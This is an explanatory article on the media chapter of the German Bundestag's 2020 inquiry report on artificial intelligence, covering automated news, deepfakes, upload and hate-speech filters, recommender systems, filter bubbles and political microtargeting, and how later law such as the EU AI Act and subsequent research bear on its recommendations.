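# Artificial intelligence and the media in the German Bundestag's 2020 inquiry report

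## The inquiry commission and its project group on media

On 28 October 2020 a commission of the German Bundestag, the federal parliament, published a report of some 800 pages on artificial intelligence (AI). Its last subject chapter, C.VII, is about AI and the media. The chapter covers software that writes news, forged video and audio, recommender systems (software that chooses and ranks content for each user), political advertising aimed at narrow groups, automated social media accounts, and the law that applies to the companies behind these services. Project Group 6, a working party of the commission, wrote the chapter between October 2019 and July 2020. The group finished more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and before the EU passed the Digital Services Act, its 2022 regulation on the duties of online platforms and search engines.

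### What an inquiry commission can do

The Bundestag sets up an inquiry commission (Enquete-Kommission) to study a question too broad for any one of its standing committees. The parliamentary groups (the parties as organised in the chamber) nominate members of parliament and outside experts, who sit together and have equal votes. A committee of inquiry is a different body, which investigates alleged misconduct and can summon witnesses. An inquiry commission only advises, and the Bundestag may debate its report and then take no action.

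Its recommendations carry political weight at most, and while the commission was still at work some members worried that they might not carry even that. A Bundestag paper of April 2020 contains written questions urging the government to act on the recommendations without delay, before anyone took steps that would be hard to undo and might run against the common good. Many recommendations are also addressed to people outside the Bundestag. Two commission members, Schröder and Röspel (2020), compiled a reading version for trade unionists that reprints passages of the report unaltered, with page numbers. In the media passages, the commission asks the EU to revise how it defines media markets, the federal government to work to have the standards of the German press code upheld wherever AI is used, and the makers of voice assistants to find ways to keep their users' media diet varied.

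The commission's full title was "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential". Four parliamentary groups moved to set it up: the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the liberal FDP and the left-wing Die Linke. The motion appears in the plenary record for 28 June 2018 (Bundestag, 2018), and the SPD group announced the decision the same day (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen*, 2018), but the commission's English summary gives the date as 26 June. The commission first met on 27 September 2018. It had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts, and Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired it. Schröder and Röspel count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups.

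Six project groups did most of the detailed work, covering business, government, health, work and education, mobility, and media. The pandemic came midway through the media group's sittings. According to the English executive summary that the Bundestag (2020) issued with the report, the groups moved to video conferences, and the commission dropped its planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. It opened an online platform for public comments in spring 2020.

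The commission declined to define AI, a term its members found awkward and emotionally charged, and concentrated on systems that learn from data. The media group also covered automation that does not need machine learning. Much of the automated journalism it examined inserts figures from a database into ready-made sentences, and it described social bots, automated accounts that pass for people, as agents programmed by hand. Part of the chapter is therefore about automation in general, which matters when comparing its findings with what later AI systems can do.

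### Who sat in Project Group 6

The group's full title was "AI and Media (Social Media, Opinion Formation, Democracy)". The table follows the list in the Bundestag's 7 September 2020 summary of the group's results and adds the experts' fields.

| Parliamentary group | Members of parliament | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Hansjörg Durz, Ronja Kemmer | Alexander Filipović (media ethics), Tina Klüwer (language technology), Jörg Müller-Lietzkow (media economics) |
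| SPD | Saskia Esken, succeeded in January 2020 by Elvan Korkmaz-Emre; Falko Mohrs (deputy, from June 2020) | Jan Kuhlen (law), Lena-Sophie Müller (digital society) |
| AfD | Joana Cotar (chair), Marc Jongen | none |
| FDP | Mario Brandenburg (deputy) | Aljoscha Burchardt (language technology) |
| Die Linke | Petra Sitte | Katharina Zweig (computer science; deputy) |
| Greens | Tabea Rößner | Stefan Heumann (technology policy; deputy) |

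The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), the official list of the six project groups, shows that each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one. This makes it less surprising that the right-wing AfD chaired the group on media and democracy. The AfD had two of that group's 13 full seats, and the governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD had eight.

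Counting by party doesn't fully show how the project group divided, though, because experts did not always side with the parliamentary group that had nominated them. Durz and Kemmer, the project group's two CDU/CSU members of parliament, later signed a dissent from its recommendations on media markets, but the CDU/CSU's experts, Filipović, Klüwer and Müller-Lietzkow, did not sign it.

### From the summary to the printed report

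The group finished its meetings in July 2020. Its September summary states the majority's position, and according to a note on the first page, dissents would come only with the final report. The commission published the summary on 25 September together with the short versions on work and mobility, as the SPD parliamentary group announced in *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), and presented its findings in a livestream three days later. On 28 October Kolbe and other members handed the complete report (printed paper 19/23700) to the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble.

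The summary and the chapter differ slightly. In its September summary, the group called a change to cartel law sensible, and "if appropriate" a digital tax. The chapter describes the tax on platforms' AI-based services as a useful instrument alongside cartel law, without the qualifier (p. 456 in Schröder and Röspel's reading version). The CDU/CSU members dissented from this section, so the softer September wording gives a poor idea of how far apart the two sides were.

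A commission member who disagrees with the majority can have a dissenting opinion (Sondervotum) printed in the report, and others may answer it with a reply (Replik). The whole report has 71 dissents and 6 replies. René Röspel, who spoke for the SPD members, said in SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that the commission's 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled.

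Every parliamentary group except Die Linke, which abstained, approved the report in the final vote. Given the number of dissents, a vote in favour meant that a group found the report acceptable as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the group supported any particular recommendation.

### The chapter's order and its two aims

After some preliminary remarks (p. 423 of the report), a long introduction covers music, film, digital games, and avatars that present programmes, which the rest of the chapter hardly mentions. The group expected AI systems to produce music good enough for commercial success in the medium term (p. 428), and noted that film-makers already used software to make actors look younger or to bring dead ones back on screen (p. 429). The chapter then explains the technology, including language processing, content generation, and recommender systems.

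The four main parts follow, each with its own recommendations. The part on media markets covers the advantage that user data gives to intermediaries, which are services such as search engines, social networks and voice assistants that select and present other people's content. The part on production covers forgeries and tools that support journalists or replace some of their work. The part on distribution covers how personalised selection affects political opinion, and the last part, on regulation, covers media law, copyright and hate speech. The distinction between production and distribution matters to the argument because the group saw AI in the newsroom as a question for journalists and publishers, whereas distribution was largely controlled by a few big internet platforms that follow no journalistic standards.

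The group pursued two aims throughout. The first, according to the September summary, was to secure independent journalism and a plural public sphere. Public service broadcasting should stay relevant to people of every age and class, and users should be able to find the content of publishers, public broadcasters and other quality media on all networks. The group justified the demand for findability by net neutrality and freedom from discrimination, which is odd, because a rule that makes some providers easier to find than others favours those providers, and somebody has to decide which media count as quality media. The second aim was to strengthen citizens' competence with digital news, permanently and at every age.

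The September summary ends with a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and risks. It lists four strengths, none of them related to AI: the constitution's guarantees of press freedom and freedom of opinion, a variety of media, independent journalism, and the balance between private and public broadcasting.

The weaknesses are more specific. Data, copyright, media and competition law had partly failed to keep up. Researchers lacked access to the platforms' data, and German media companies often depended on firms from outside the EU for their AI. People who could check whether a recording was genuine were scattered across research departments, newsroom networks and the Federal Criminal Police Office. The group, half of whose members were legislators, also wrote that legislators, governments and administrations did not yet know enough about AI.

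The group saw opportunities in faster routine news on weather and traffic, coverage of minority sports that no newsroom would pay a reporter to follow, and software that helps to spot forgeries and hate speech for a human to review. It also imagined AI that detects when users see only opinions they agree with and adjusts their recommendations. The risks it named were media concentration, radicalisation and disinformation through personalised content and advertising, and immature filters that block lawful speech. On filters, the group also raised the legal concern that the state might end up leaving the enforcement of law to algorithms and private companies.

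### Why much of this was not the Bundestag's to decide

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, leaves legislation to the 16 states on any subject it does not assign to the federation, including broadcasting. In 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plan for a television company under federal control. It ruled that the federation may regulate the transmission of signals, but that the states are responsible for programmes and the organisation of broadcasters. This arrangement was shaped by memories of centrally directed radio under National Socialism. The states legislate jointly by treaty, and their regulators, the state media authorities, supervise private broadcasters and online media. The State Media Treaty, the first to also cover intermediaries, came into force in November 2020, days after the commission had handed over its report.

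The project group named telecommunications, the economy, cartel law, public welfare and criminal law as fields where federal powers might overlap with media regulation. Two federal statutes, the Telemedia Act and the Network Enforcement Act, already applied to online services. The Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to deal with complaints about unlawful content. The group wanted to combine federal and state rules into one coherent regime (p. 483), with better coordination to avoid duplicate structures.

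The project group recommended modernising and strengthening the state media authorities and rethinking the make-up of their boards, but the Bundestag has no say over either, and the states as such had no seat in the commission. The Bundestag does have authority over cartel law, a digital tax, copyright and research funding, which the group also addressed. *Algorithmen in digitalen Medien und ihr Einfluss auf die Meinungsbildung* (2022), a study by the Bundestag's technology assessment office, shows that two ways of controlling media concentration were still under discussion after the inquiry. One was to bring intermediaries under the concentration rules of the State Media Treaty, and the other was to leave the control of concentration to cartel law alone.

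### Media literacy

The second aim faces the same limit, because the states are also responsible for schools. In the chapter's fullest passage on this aim (p. 477), the group called for informing the public about filtering systems and investing in the media literacy of all citizens. It said young people should learn to question information and sources and to use a variety of channels, and that schools should teach this across subjects. It also said older people should be able to maintain and improve their skills with digital news, and thought state funding for programmes to help them advisable.

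In the September summary, the project group added that the teaching should present the opportunities and risks of AI in the media objectively and give people a working knowledge of recommender systems and voice assistants. It also wanted people to understand that services that look free collect their data in exchange. The group thought few users know how much data companies collect or how they use it.

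The group wanted the state to hold off regulating filter bubbles, in which personalisation shows users only content that fits their views, until research had established their extent and effects. It thought more education was necessary "in any case". This was a comparatively safe recommendation, easy to approve and hard to hold anyone to, because the group named no sum, deadline or responsible body in the summary or in the passages that Schröder and Röspel reprint.

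Later advisers have recommended much the same. In 2024 Grünke, Litsche and Starchenko called stronger media literacy essential in *Demokratiekompetenz stärken*, a study for the state media authorities, with generative AI now the main reason. On 31 August 2026 a federal expert commission on protecting minors in the media presented its recommendations, published by the federal ministry for education and family affairs (BMBFSFJ, 2026). They include AI literacy in education, media literacy programmes in which secondary school pupils teach one another, and a basic grounding in AI for children called "KI-Seepferdchen", after the seahorse badge German children earn for their first swimming test. Some of this is new, but much of it repeats what Project Group 6 had asked of schools six years earlier, which suggests that schools had made little progress on it.

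## Machine-written news, deepfakes and automatic filters

The project group was more specific about individual kinds of software than about schools. Law and practice have since changed, so most of its recommendations on automated news, deepfakes (AI forgeries that show real people saying or doing things they did not) and automatic filters can now be checked.

### News written from templates

The programs that fill ready-made sentences with figures work from tables of traffic data, weather data or sports results, according to the Bundestag's September summary. Suppose a data provider delivers this row about an invented football match:

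| Home | Away | Half-time | Final score | Winner's scorers | Winner's league position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV Altbrück | TSV Moorfeld | 0–1 | 4–1 | Demir (3), Kraus (1) | 2 |

A typical program first works out what the row contains only indirectly: Altbrück won, and had been behind at half-time. It then runs through rules that an editor wrote in advance. One rule might be that if the winner trailed at half-time, the report opens with "[winner] came from behind to beat [loser] [score]". Another might add "[player] scored [number] goals" whenever somebody scored three or more. The program fills the gaps and puts the sentences in order:

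*SV Altbrück came from behind to beat TSV Moorfeld 4–1. Demir scored three goals. Altbrück are now second in the table.*

The same rules can produce reports on several hundred matches in seconds, but they can only use the data in the table. If the referee sent off Moorfeld's goalkeeper at half-time and the table has no column for red cards, the report leaves out the most likely reason for the comeback. If the data provider mixes up the two teams, the report still reads fluently but names the wrong winner.

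The group concluded that such software could take over only short, standardised texts based on plenty of figures. In its view, algorithms could not yet take over research, conversations with informants, reporting from the scene or committed commentary. This fitted newspapers' practice at the time. In *Nicht besonders clever*, a critical article on the commission's report, Hoffmann (2020) noted that automated articles dealt mostly with the weather, sport and share prices. Hoffmann thought the commission had found no convincing answers to the questions AI raises for journalism.

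The group saw a danger that newsrooms forced to save money might use AI to cope with the cuts, and so speed up the move from slow investigative work to formats that catch attention quickly (p. 458 in Schröder and Röspel's reading version). It also knew of systems that generate text without templates, but discussed them mainly as a possible source of fake news in large quantities (p. 435).

The group's first recommendation was that public bodies create and expand open data, which it called a necessary step because commercial providers hold most of the figures that template programs need. Open data helps with traffic and weather, which public authorities measure, but hardly with football. The group also wanted guidelines for AI in journalism modelled on the press code, the German press's own rules of conduct (p. 462).

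The two versions of the group's findings differ on labelling. In the September summary, the group recommended consistent, uniform labels on AI-generated texts, because a journalist's credibility depends partly on the name above the article. In the chapter, it wrote only that such labels seem "desirable" from an editorial point of view (p. 462). However, the group went further in one respect in the chapter, suggesting that legislators could extend existing rules on disclosing automated communication, along the lines of a rule for automated stock market reports. The notice might also state whether a human had edited the text and, if so, who.

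German newsrooms have since gone well beyond templates. In 2025 the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) published a white paper based on a survey of media organisations. Nearly all of them had started experimenting with AI on simple, repetitive tasks, roughly where the group had expected it to be useful. Small organisations mostly wanted to save time on particular jobs, medium-sized ones also wanted to develop their journalism, and large ones were often trying to transform the whole organisation. Data protection concerns and other obstacles had caused delays.

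The group's list of work that machines could not do is now partly out of date. A language model can draft a commentary or search documents, and an editor may find the result usable. A reporter still has to visit a flooded village or persuade an official to talk. The group had said only that machines could not do the listed work "for the time being", so it was not exactly wrong. But its recommendations gave newsrooms little help with software that can write on any subject and may invent facts.

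### Labels under the AI Act

The EU has now made some labels compulsory. Article 50 of its 2024 AI Act places separate duties on providers, who put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. Providers must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark. Deployers who publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this.

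The duty to label text does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper therefore needs no label on a machine-written draft that an editor has checked before printing. The project group, by contrast, wanted to tell readers that software had written a text and, where appropriate, which human had edited it.

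Template programs probably fall outside the Act. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by humans, and the football program above is such a system. So the kind of automated article that the group knew best and wanted labelled may still appear without a label.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Kovalchuk's *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (2026). A few days earlier, an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, had postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. It did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. For these duties, it gave extra time only to providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August. As the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final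 green light* (2026) explained, they had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, a deadline that has now also passed.

Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and publishers need not label older material retroactively, according to the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The European Commission has issued guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, mentioned in the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

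German state politicians have been less eager to act on journalism. In March 2025 the Bavarian parliament's committee for science and the arts recommended rejecting a Green motion on the transparent use of AI in journalism (Bayerischer Landtag's *Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz im Journalismus transparent gestalten!* (2025)).

### Deepfakes and the missing testing body

People were retouching photographs for propaganda long before computers. The group thought AI had made forgery cheaper and precise enough to deceive without visible traces of editing. It wanted forgeries to be provable both by technical analysis and from the context.

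In September the group recommended setting up a single independent institution to help with technical checks of media content. The chapter instead recommends funding "independent institutions" (p. 465), which journalists, prosecutors, companies and ministries could use. The group also wanted more money for research on detecting deepfakes, because media forensics was a small field everywhere, and it asked the federal government to help the states build forensic skills at universities.

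The Bundestag's technology assessment office has since returned to the subject with a short study by Octavia Madeira and Steffen Albrecht. *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* appeared as a Bundestag printed paper on 30 January 2026. Its legal section describes the law as it stood at the end of 2024, with updates from August 2025.

The study cites success rates of up to 99 per cent for some detectors, and a range of 62 to 99 per cent for video in an American overview. But developers measure these rates on particular collections of forgeries, and performance usually drops sharply when the images or the compression change, or when the forger has used another method. Researchers in Switzerland who tried out detectors got both false alarms and missed forgeries, and warned that such tools could undermine trust in genuine recordings. The results were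 also often unclear, because a detector gives a probability when a newsroom needs to decide whether to publish.

Detection also has a built-in weakness, because forgers can use detectors to improve their fakes. They often use a pair of neural networks, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The generator adjusts in response to the discriminator's output until its images pass as real. Anyone who obtains a new detector can use it as the discriminator and train a generator to evade it. Publishing detectors openly is therefore good for transparency but also makes them available to forgers.

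Marking genuine material is the main alternative. A camera or a broadcaster can attach a cryptographic signature that reveals later changes. This works well only if most of an industry takes part. Otherwise, a missing signature may mean that the material is forged or that the broadcaster never joined the scheme.

The fears about elections have so far not come true. The Bundestag's assessors reported many political deepfakes but no clear evidence that they had swayed a campaign. Experts regard pornographic deepfakes as the most common kind. The assessors also described the harm done when people dismiss genuine recordings as fake. In Pennsylvania, prosecutors publicly accused a woman of making defamatory deepfakes, but the videos turned out to be authentic. In a US lawsuit, Elon Musk argued that a video of him praising Tesla's driving software might be forged. An independent laboratory would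 be useful to a court in such cases because it could confirm that a recording is real as well as expose a fake.

Funding for research did follow. The federal research ministry funded Fake-ID, a project on automatic detection in, for example, identity checks by video call. In autumn 2024 the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation gave twelve teams 13 months to build prototypes, and in May 2025 it chose seven for a second stage. DFKI's *Targeting deepfakes* presents News-Polygraph, a project to detect manipulated media. According to Berlin Partner's promotional article *Berlin gets it right* (2026), one participant, the company Gretchen AI, already works with public broadcasters and is building a database of verified facts with the news agency dpa.

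In their chapter on possible measures, the assessors discuss detectors, watermarks, advice centres for victims and crisis teams, but they neither name nor propose an independent testing body of the kind the group had in mind. Germany appears to have projects and companies instead of the permanent service the group wanted. Such a service is still needed, because even people who verify information for a living in security agencies, the media or insurance find deepfakes difficult, according to *Multimodale Deepfake-Erkennung in der Praxis*, a paper on a prototype meant to support them.

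Article 50 adds a duty to disclose deepfakes, with a lighter notice requirement for obvious art, satire and fiction. The duty does not apply to private individuals acting for purely personal purposes, and someone trying to deceive voters is unlikely to add a label. Labels also don't always help. The assessors describe fake videos of Pope Leo XIV that reached huge audiences although their makers had marked them as fictitious. In August 2025, an AI-watermarked video of Indonesia's finance minister insulting teachers spread widely and reportedly fuelled violent protests.

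The Omnibus goes beyond labelling and bans AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The transition period ended on 2 December 2026, as FEDIL noted.

### Copyright filters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive obliges large platforms to act against unauthorised uploads of protected works. Users upload far too much for staff to review, so in practice this means using upload filters, software that checks content for infringements as it arrives. The September summary covers the group's discussion of these filters.

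The group regarded finding copies as a largely solved technical problem, well suited to machine learning. A filter computes a compact "fingerprint" from the picture or sound of each work registered by a rights holder, then does the same for every upload and looks for matches. A good fingerprint still matches if a user mirrors the film or adds noise.

However, an overlap does not prove an infringement. The same twenty seconds of a feature film could appear in a pirated compilation, a review that quotes the scene to criticise it, a parody, or a broadcaster's licensed upload. The fingerprint is identical in all four cases, but the law may well allow the last three. To recognise the quotation or the parody, software would have to interpret the context of the clip. To recognise the licence, it would need information about a contract that is not in the file, so better pattern recognition alone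 would not help.

The group therefore strongly advised against routinely using AI upload filters without human control and evaluation. This advice applied as long as software could not clearly recognise context and licences, or nobody could mark them.

Germany's solution, the Copyright Service Provider Act (Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz), came into force on 1 August 2021 and relies heavily on that last possibility. It does not require a filter to recognise a parody. Instead it presumes that certain uploads are lawful, and the platform has to leave them online until someone has dealt with a complaint. To benefit, an upload must in general contain less than half of another person's work and combine it with other material. It must also meet one of two further conditions:

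- The borrowed part is tiny: up to 15 seconds of film or of sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image, and the use earns no significant money.
- The user has flagged the use as legally permitted, for example as a quotation or parody.

The platform tells the rights holder about the upload, and the rights holder can complain. An impartial human must then decide within a week. If a person acting for a trusted rights holder has checked the upload and declares that it is plainly unlawful and does serious economic harm, the platform must block it immediately while the complaint is pending.

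The law therefore gave the group part of what it wanted. Humans decide disputed cases, but mostly after publication, and a filter may still block an upload automatically when it falls outside the presumption. The thresholds are crude, since a 16-second clip is no more likely to infringe copyright than a 14-second one, but a machine can measure them, unlike irony. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the risk in April 2022, when it upheld Article 17 against a challenge from Poland. It held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

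### Hate speech filters

Hate speech often has no original for a filter to match. The group found in the September summary that automatic filters could not reliably detect and remove it, above all in borderline cases that depend on context. It listed irony, allusion, exaggeration, mockery, parody, quotation and sociolect (the way a particular social group talks). A newspaper comment that repeats a racist slogan to condemn it contains the same words as the slogan.

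The group thought software could do a first sorting of comments and expected its accuracy to improve gradually. It wanted more research on how software handles meaning, and insisted that filters must not flag or block unobjectionable comments. It added, in a recommendation in the chapter otherwise about voice assistants, that humans must always make the final assessment where speech may be criminal (p. 434).

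A hypothetical example shows why the group worried about lawful speech. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million comments, or 10,000, are unlawful. A filter that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the rest would flag 9,000 unlawful comments and 19,800 lawful ones. If it deleted everything it flagged, more than two thirds of the deleted comments would be lawful. The same filter would be very useful for choosing what moderators should read first.

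The group described the law less carefully. According to the September summary, the Network Enforcement Act obliged operators to remove or block "presumably unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint. The Act set that deadline only for *manifestly* unlawful content. For other unlawful content the general limit was seven days, and a network could take longer if the decision depended on disputed facts or if it referred the case to a recognised self-regulatory body. The summary's wording also suggests that search engines had these duties, but the Act applied to social networks, including video platforms where users share content.

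The mistake matters because comments that use irony or quotation are seldom manifestly unlawful. The networks had a week or more to review the comments that most needed a human reader, so the deadline itself did not force them to leave the decision to software. However, the incentives favoured deletion, because a network that systematically failed to handle complaints risked a fine of up to €50 million, while the Act set no comparable penalty for deleting too much.

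In 2024 the Digital Services Act replaced most of the earlier Act, including its 24-hour rule. The newer law sets no fixed deadlines for deletion, which some critics cited by the Bundestag's assessors consider a weakness. Official deletion orders could make up for this, but the assessors doubted that authorities could keep up. A central reporting office at the Federal Criminal Police Office received nearly 21,000 reports between June 2021 and February 2024. It classed 88 per cent as relevant under criminal law, most of them as incitement to hatred.

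Many of the filters the group had in mind scored each comment more or less by itself. A large language model can process the whole thread along with the platform's rules, and it can often recognise quotation or sarcasm. The group's 2020 verdict is therefore a poor guide to what such software can do now. But some judgments still depend on facts outside the text. An accusation may be defamatory only if it is false, and whether a slur is an insult can depend on who is talking to whom.

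A ruling on deepfakes suggests one workable division of labour, in which a person judges whether a video is unlawful and software then searches for copies. The doctor and science journalist Eckart von Hirschhausen went to court over several very similar forged videos in which he appeared to advertise products. In March 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt held that once a platform knows one such video is unlawful, it can reasonably be expected to look for others that are identical or essentially the same.

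## Personalised news, political advertising and social bots

Platforms use filters to decide what to remove. Far more remains than anyone could read, so they use recommender systems to decide what each user sees first. The project group explained that platforms need these systems because people take in news one item at a time and have limited time each day (p. 435 in Schröder and Röspel's reading version). A newspaper could rely on fixed sections and an editor's judgement, but platforms have thousands of sources and increasingly leave the sorting to software.

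### How software ranks a feed

A 2022 study of algorithms and opinion by the Bundestag's technology assessment office outlined how platforms rank content for each user. A platform records what users click on, how long they stay, whom they know and where they are, and uses this data to build a profile of each user. The software then estimates how likely a user is to click or comment on each available item, typically from what people with similar profiles did. It combines these estimates into a score for each item, using weights the company has chosen, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. The user's reactions are added to the profile, which is then used for the next ranking.

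The choice of score makes a big difference. Here are four invented items, with estimates for one user and a mark from 0 to 1 that an editor gave each item for public importance:

| Item | Chance of click | Chance of comment | Editor's mark | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister insults rival on talk show | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Fire brigade frees cat from chimney | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
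| Rail strike starts at midnight | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Town council to close two schools | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Score A rewards engagement. It adds the chance of a click to five times the chance of a comment, because people who comment tend to come back. The user sees the insult first, then the cat, the strike and the schools. Score B adds the chance of a click to the editor's mark, which puts the strike first, then the schools, the insult and the cat. Both feeds are personalised. If this user never took the train and had only a 0.10 chance of clicking on the strike, score B would put the schools first.

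Score A does not depend on whether an item is true or important. For the company this is not a defect, because its advertising income depends on attention. The group also wrote in the Bundestag's September summary that recommendations tend to follow business interests. Newspapers funded by advertising want attention too, but the group thought they lacked the large amounts of personal data and the software to pursue it user by user. The contrast was already less clear than that, because newsrooms also use algorithms to test which headlines attract the most clicks, as the Bundestag's assessors noted.

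### The group's case against personalised news channels

The group used the term "algorithmically personalised news channel" for a news feed that a recommender system selects for each user. Such selection had become the most common way for people aged 18 to 24 to get news (p. 472). In the chapter, the group wrote that decisions about the selection of news determine the variety and character of public debate, whereas in September it had written only that they *can*.

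It also warned that the systems were easy to manipulate. The table shows one way to do this. If a few hundred accounts post coordinated comments on the talk show insult, the software will raise its estimate of how many comments the item attracts, and may then show it to other users with similar profiles.

The group concluded that these channels would have to be designed differently to suit political communication (p. 473). It thought companies too often built them for purely commercial ends, using marketing principles, whereas communication depends on truthfulness, trust and a connection with reality. Despite this fundamental criticism, its proposal was mild: society should discuss whether personalised news channels and targeted political advertising need a common standard, and research should come first (p. 474). The group did not say what criteria a better ranking should use.

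The states have since partly addressed this through an amendment to the State Media Treaty, which requires recommender systems to let people form opinions openly and debate broadly, but only at public broadcasters. Score B is a crude attempt at something similar. It needs an editor whom users trust and who has legal authority to award the marks, which is easier to arrange at a public broadcaster than on a platform that carries everybody's posts.

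### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The group's best-known worry was that personalisation might cut people off from opposing views. It discussed filter bubbles, which Eli Pariser had warned of in 2011, and echo chambers, groups so uniform in opinion that members hear their own position confirmed from all sides. It blamed both on a combination of software that puts familiar material first and people's wish to have their opinions confirmed (pp. 475–476).

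The chapter is inconsistent about how serious a danger personalised news poses. On p. 476 the group wrote that one can assume personalised news sources prevent constructive engagement with other political opinions, and saw this as a potential danger to democracy and social cohesion. On p. 477 it rejected the strict form of Pariser's filter bubble concept and thought other structures of communication could influence public opinion more than algorithmic filtering does. It then called for measures against bubbles "as far as they exist", and on p. 478 it made state regulation conditional on firm proof.

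One can reconcile most of this, since even a weak tendency may be worth watching, but "prevent" is a strong word for an effect whose size the group considered unknown. The condition for regulation was also hard to meet, because much of the proof would have to come from data the platforms controlled. In the meantime, the group suggested greater transparency, such as a notice telling users that the platform had filtered their content by certain characteristics. It preferred voluntary commitments on transparency but did not exclude rules.

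The group cited a University of Ulm study as evidence that algorithms make bubbles worse (p. 476). The group's wording closely matches *AfD-Wähler und junge Erwachsene in der Filterblase* (Universität Ulm, 2020), a press release about a survey by psychologists there. The survey, published in *Age, gender, personality, ideological attitudes and individual differences* (Sindermann, Elhai and colleagues, 2020), covered 1,681 German-speaking volunteers, who reported which news sources they had used in the past six months. They had heard of the survey through the media, and two thirds of them were women. On average they named almost eight sources. Only 73 people, or 4.34 per cent, got their news exclusively from social media feeds, and their average age was 24.

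Sindermann and colleagues assumed that people who use fewer sources run a higher risk of ending up in a bubble, and that those who rely on feeds alone run the highest. They did not examine anyone's feed or measure how an algorithm had changed it. The group therefore presented an assumption as a finding when it wrote that, according to the study, algorithmic filtering strengthens bubbles. The mistake was easy to make because the press release opens with the claim that the researchers had established the connection. Its headline also mentions AfD voters, although the survey included only 49 of them, who used 7.2 sources on average, compared with 8.0 for CDU/CSU supporters.

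The finding that few people relied on feeds alone would have been more useful to the chapter, and other research from the time was consistent with this. Sindermann and colleagues mention an analysis of what 1,000 Danes saw on Facebook over 14 days, which estimated that between 10 and 27.8 per cent of them were in a filter bubble. In January 2020 the science news service idw announced a paper by Scharkow, Mangold, Stier and Breuer, who had studied web browsing records and found that social networks and other intermediaries increased people's exposure to news and made it more varied. The group's statement in September that nobody had systematically analysed filter bubbles in Germany or Europe was therefore an exaggeration.

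Two years later the Bundestag's assessors found fears of widespread filter bubbles largely unfounded on the evidence then available. Researchers considered the importance of filter bubbles in search engines unproven. Their conclusions about social media varied, partly because they defined the terms differently, but most research on Europe was sceptical. The great majority of users regularly came across opinions contrary to their own, except for people close to extremist groups and believers in conspiracy theories. One experiment also found that YouTube users could end up in a bubble if they kept following its recommendations. Germans also relied on feeds less than the debate suggested. In a 2021 survey that the assessors cite, Facebook was the social network most used for news, but only 18 per cent of adult internet users used it for that.

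More recent experiments mostly support this conclusion about isolation, but they also show that ranking can affect politics in other ways. In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Liu and colleagues built a YouTube-like video site and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy opinions, at least in the short term.

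In a study published in *Science* the same year, Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and a browser extension moved them up or down. On a 100-point scale, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

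Gauthier and colleagues reported a larger experiment on X in *Nature* in 2026. For seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch.

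None of these effects requires a filter bubble. A user who sees both sides every day can still grow more hostile, or drift in one direction, because of what the software puts first. The group therefore chose the wrong test when it made regulation depend on proof of bubbles. However, the experiments on X are American, and their results may not apply to Germany, which has six or seven parties and strong public broadcasters.

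### Political microtargeting

Political microtargeting applies the same methods to paid messages. A campaign or platform collects data about people, predicts who will respond to a message, and shows it only to them. A party could promise tenants a rent cap while assuring landlords that it would protect their property. Neither group would see the other's advertisement, whereas everybody could compare the two promises if they were on posters.

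The group made three demands (pp. 474–475). The most urgent was research into how microtargeting affects voting decisions. It also wanted users to be able to find out why they were seeing an advertisement, in more detail than they can for offline advertisements. Finally, it wanted limits on the personal behavioural data that campaigns may use, with postal election advertising as a model. Before an election, German parties can obtain the names and addresses of voters in particular age groups from the registration offices, but not a record of what those voters read or buy. The group acknowledged that the EU's data protection law already restricted microtargeting.

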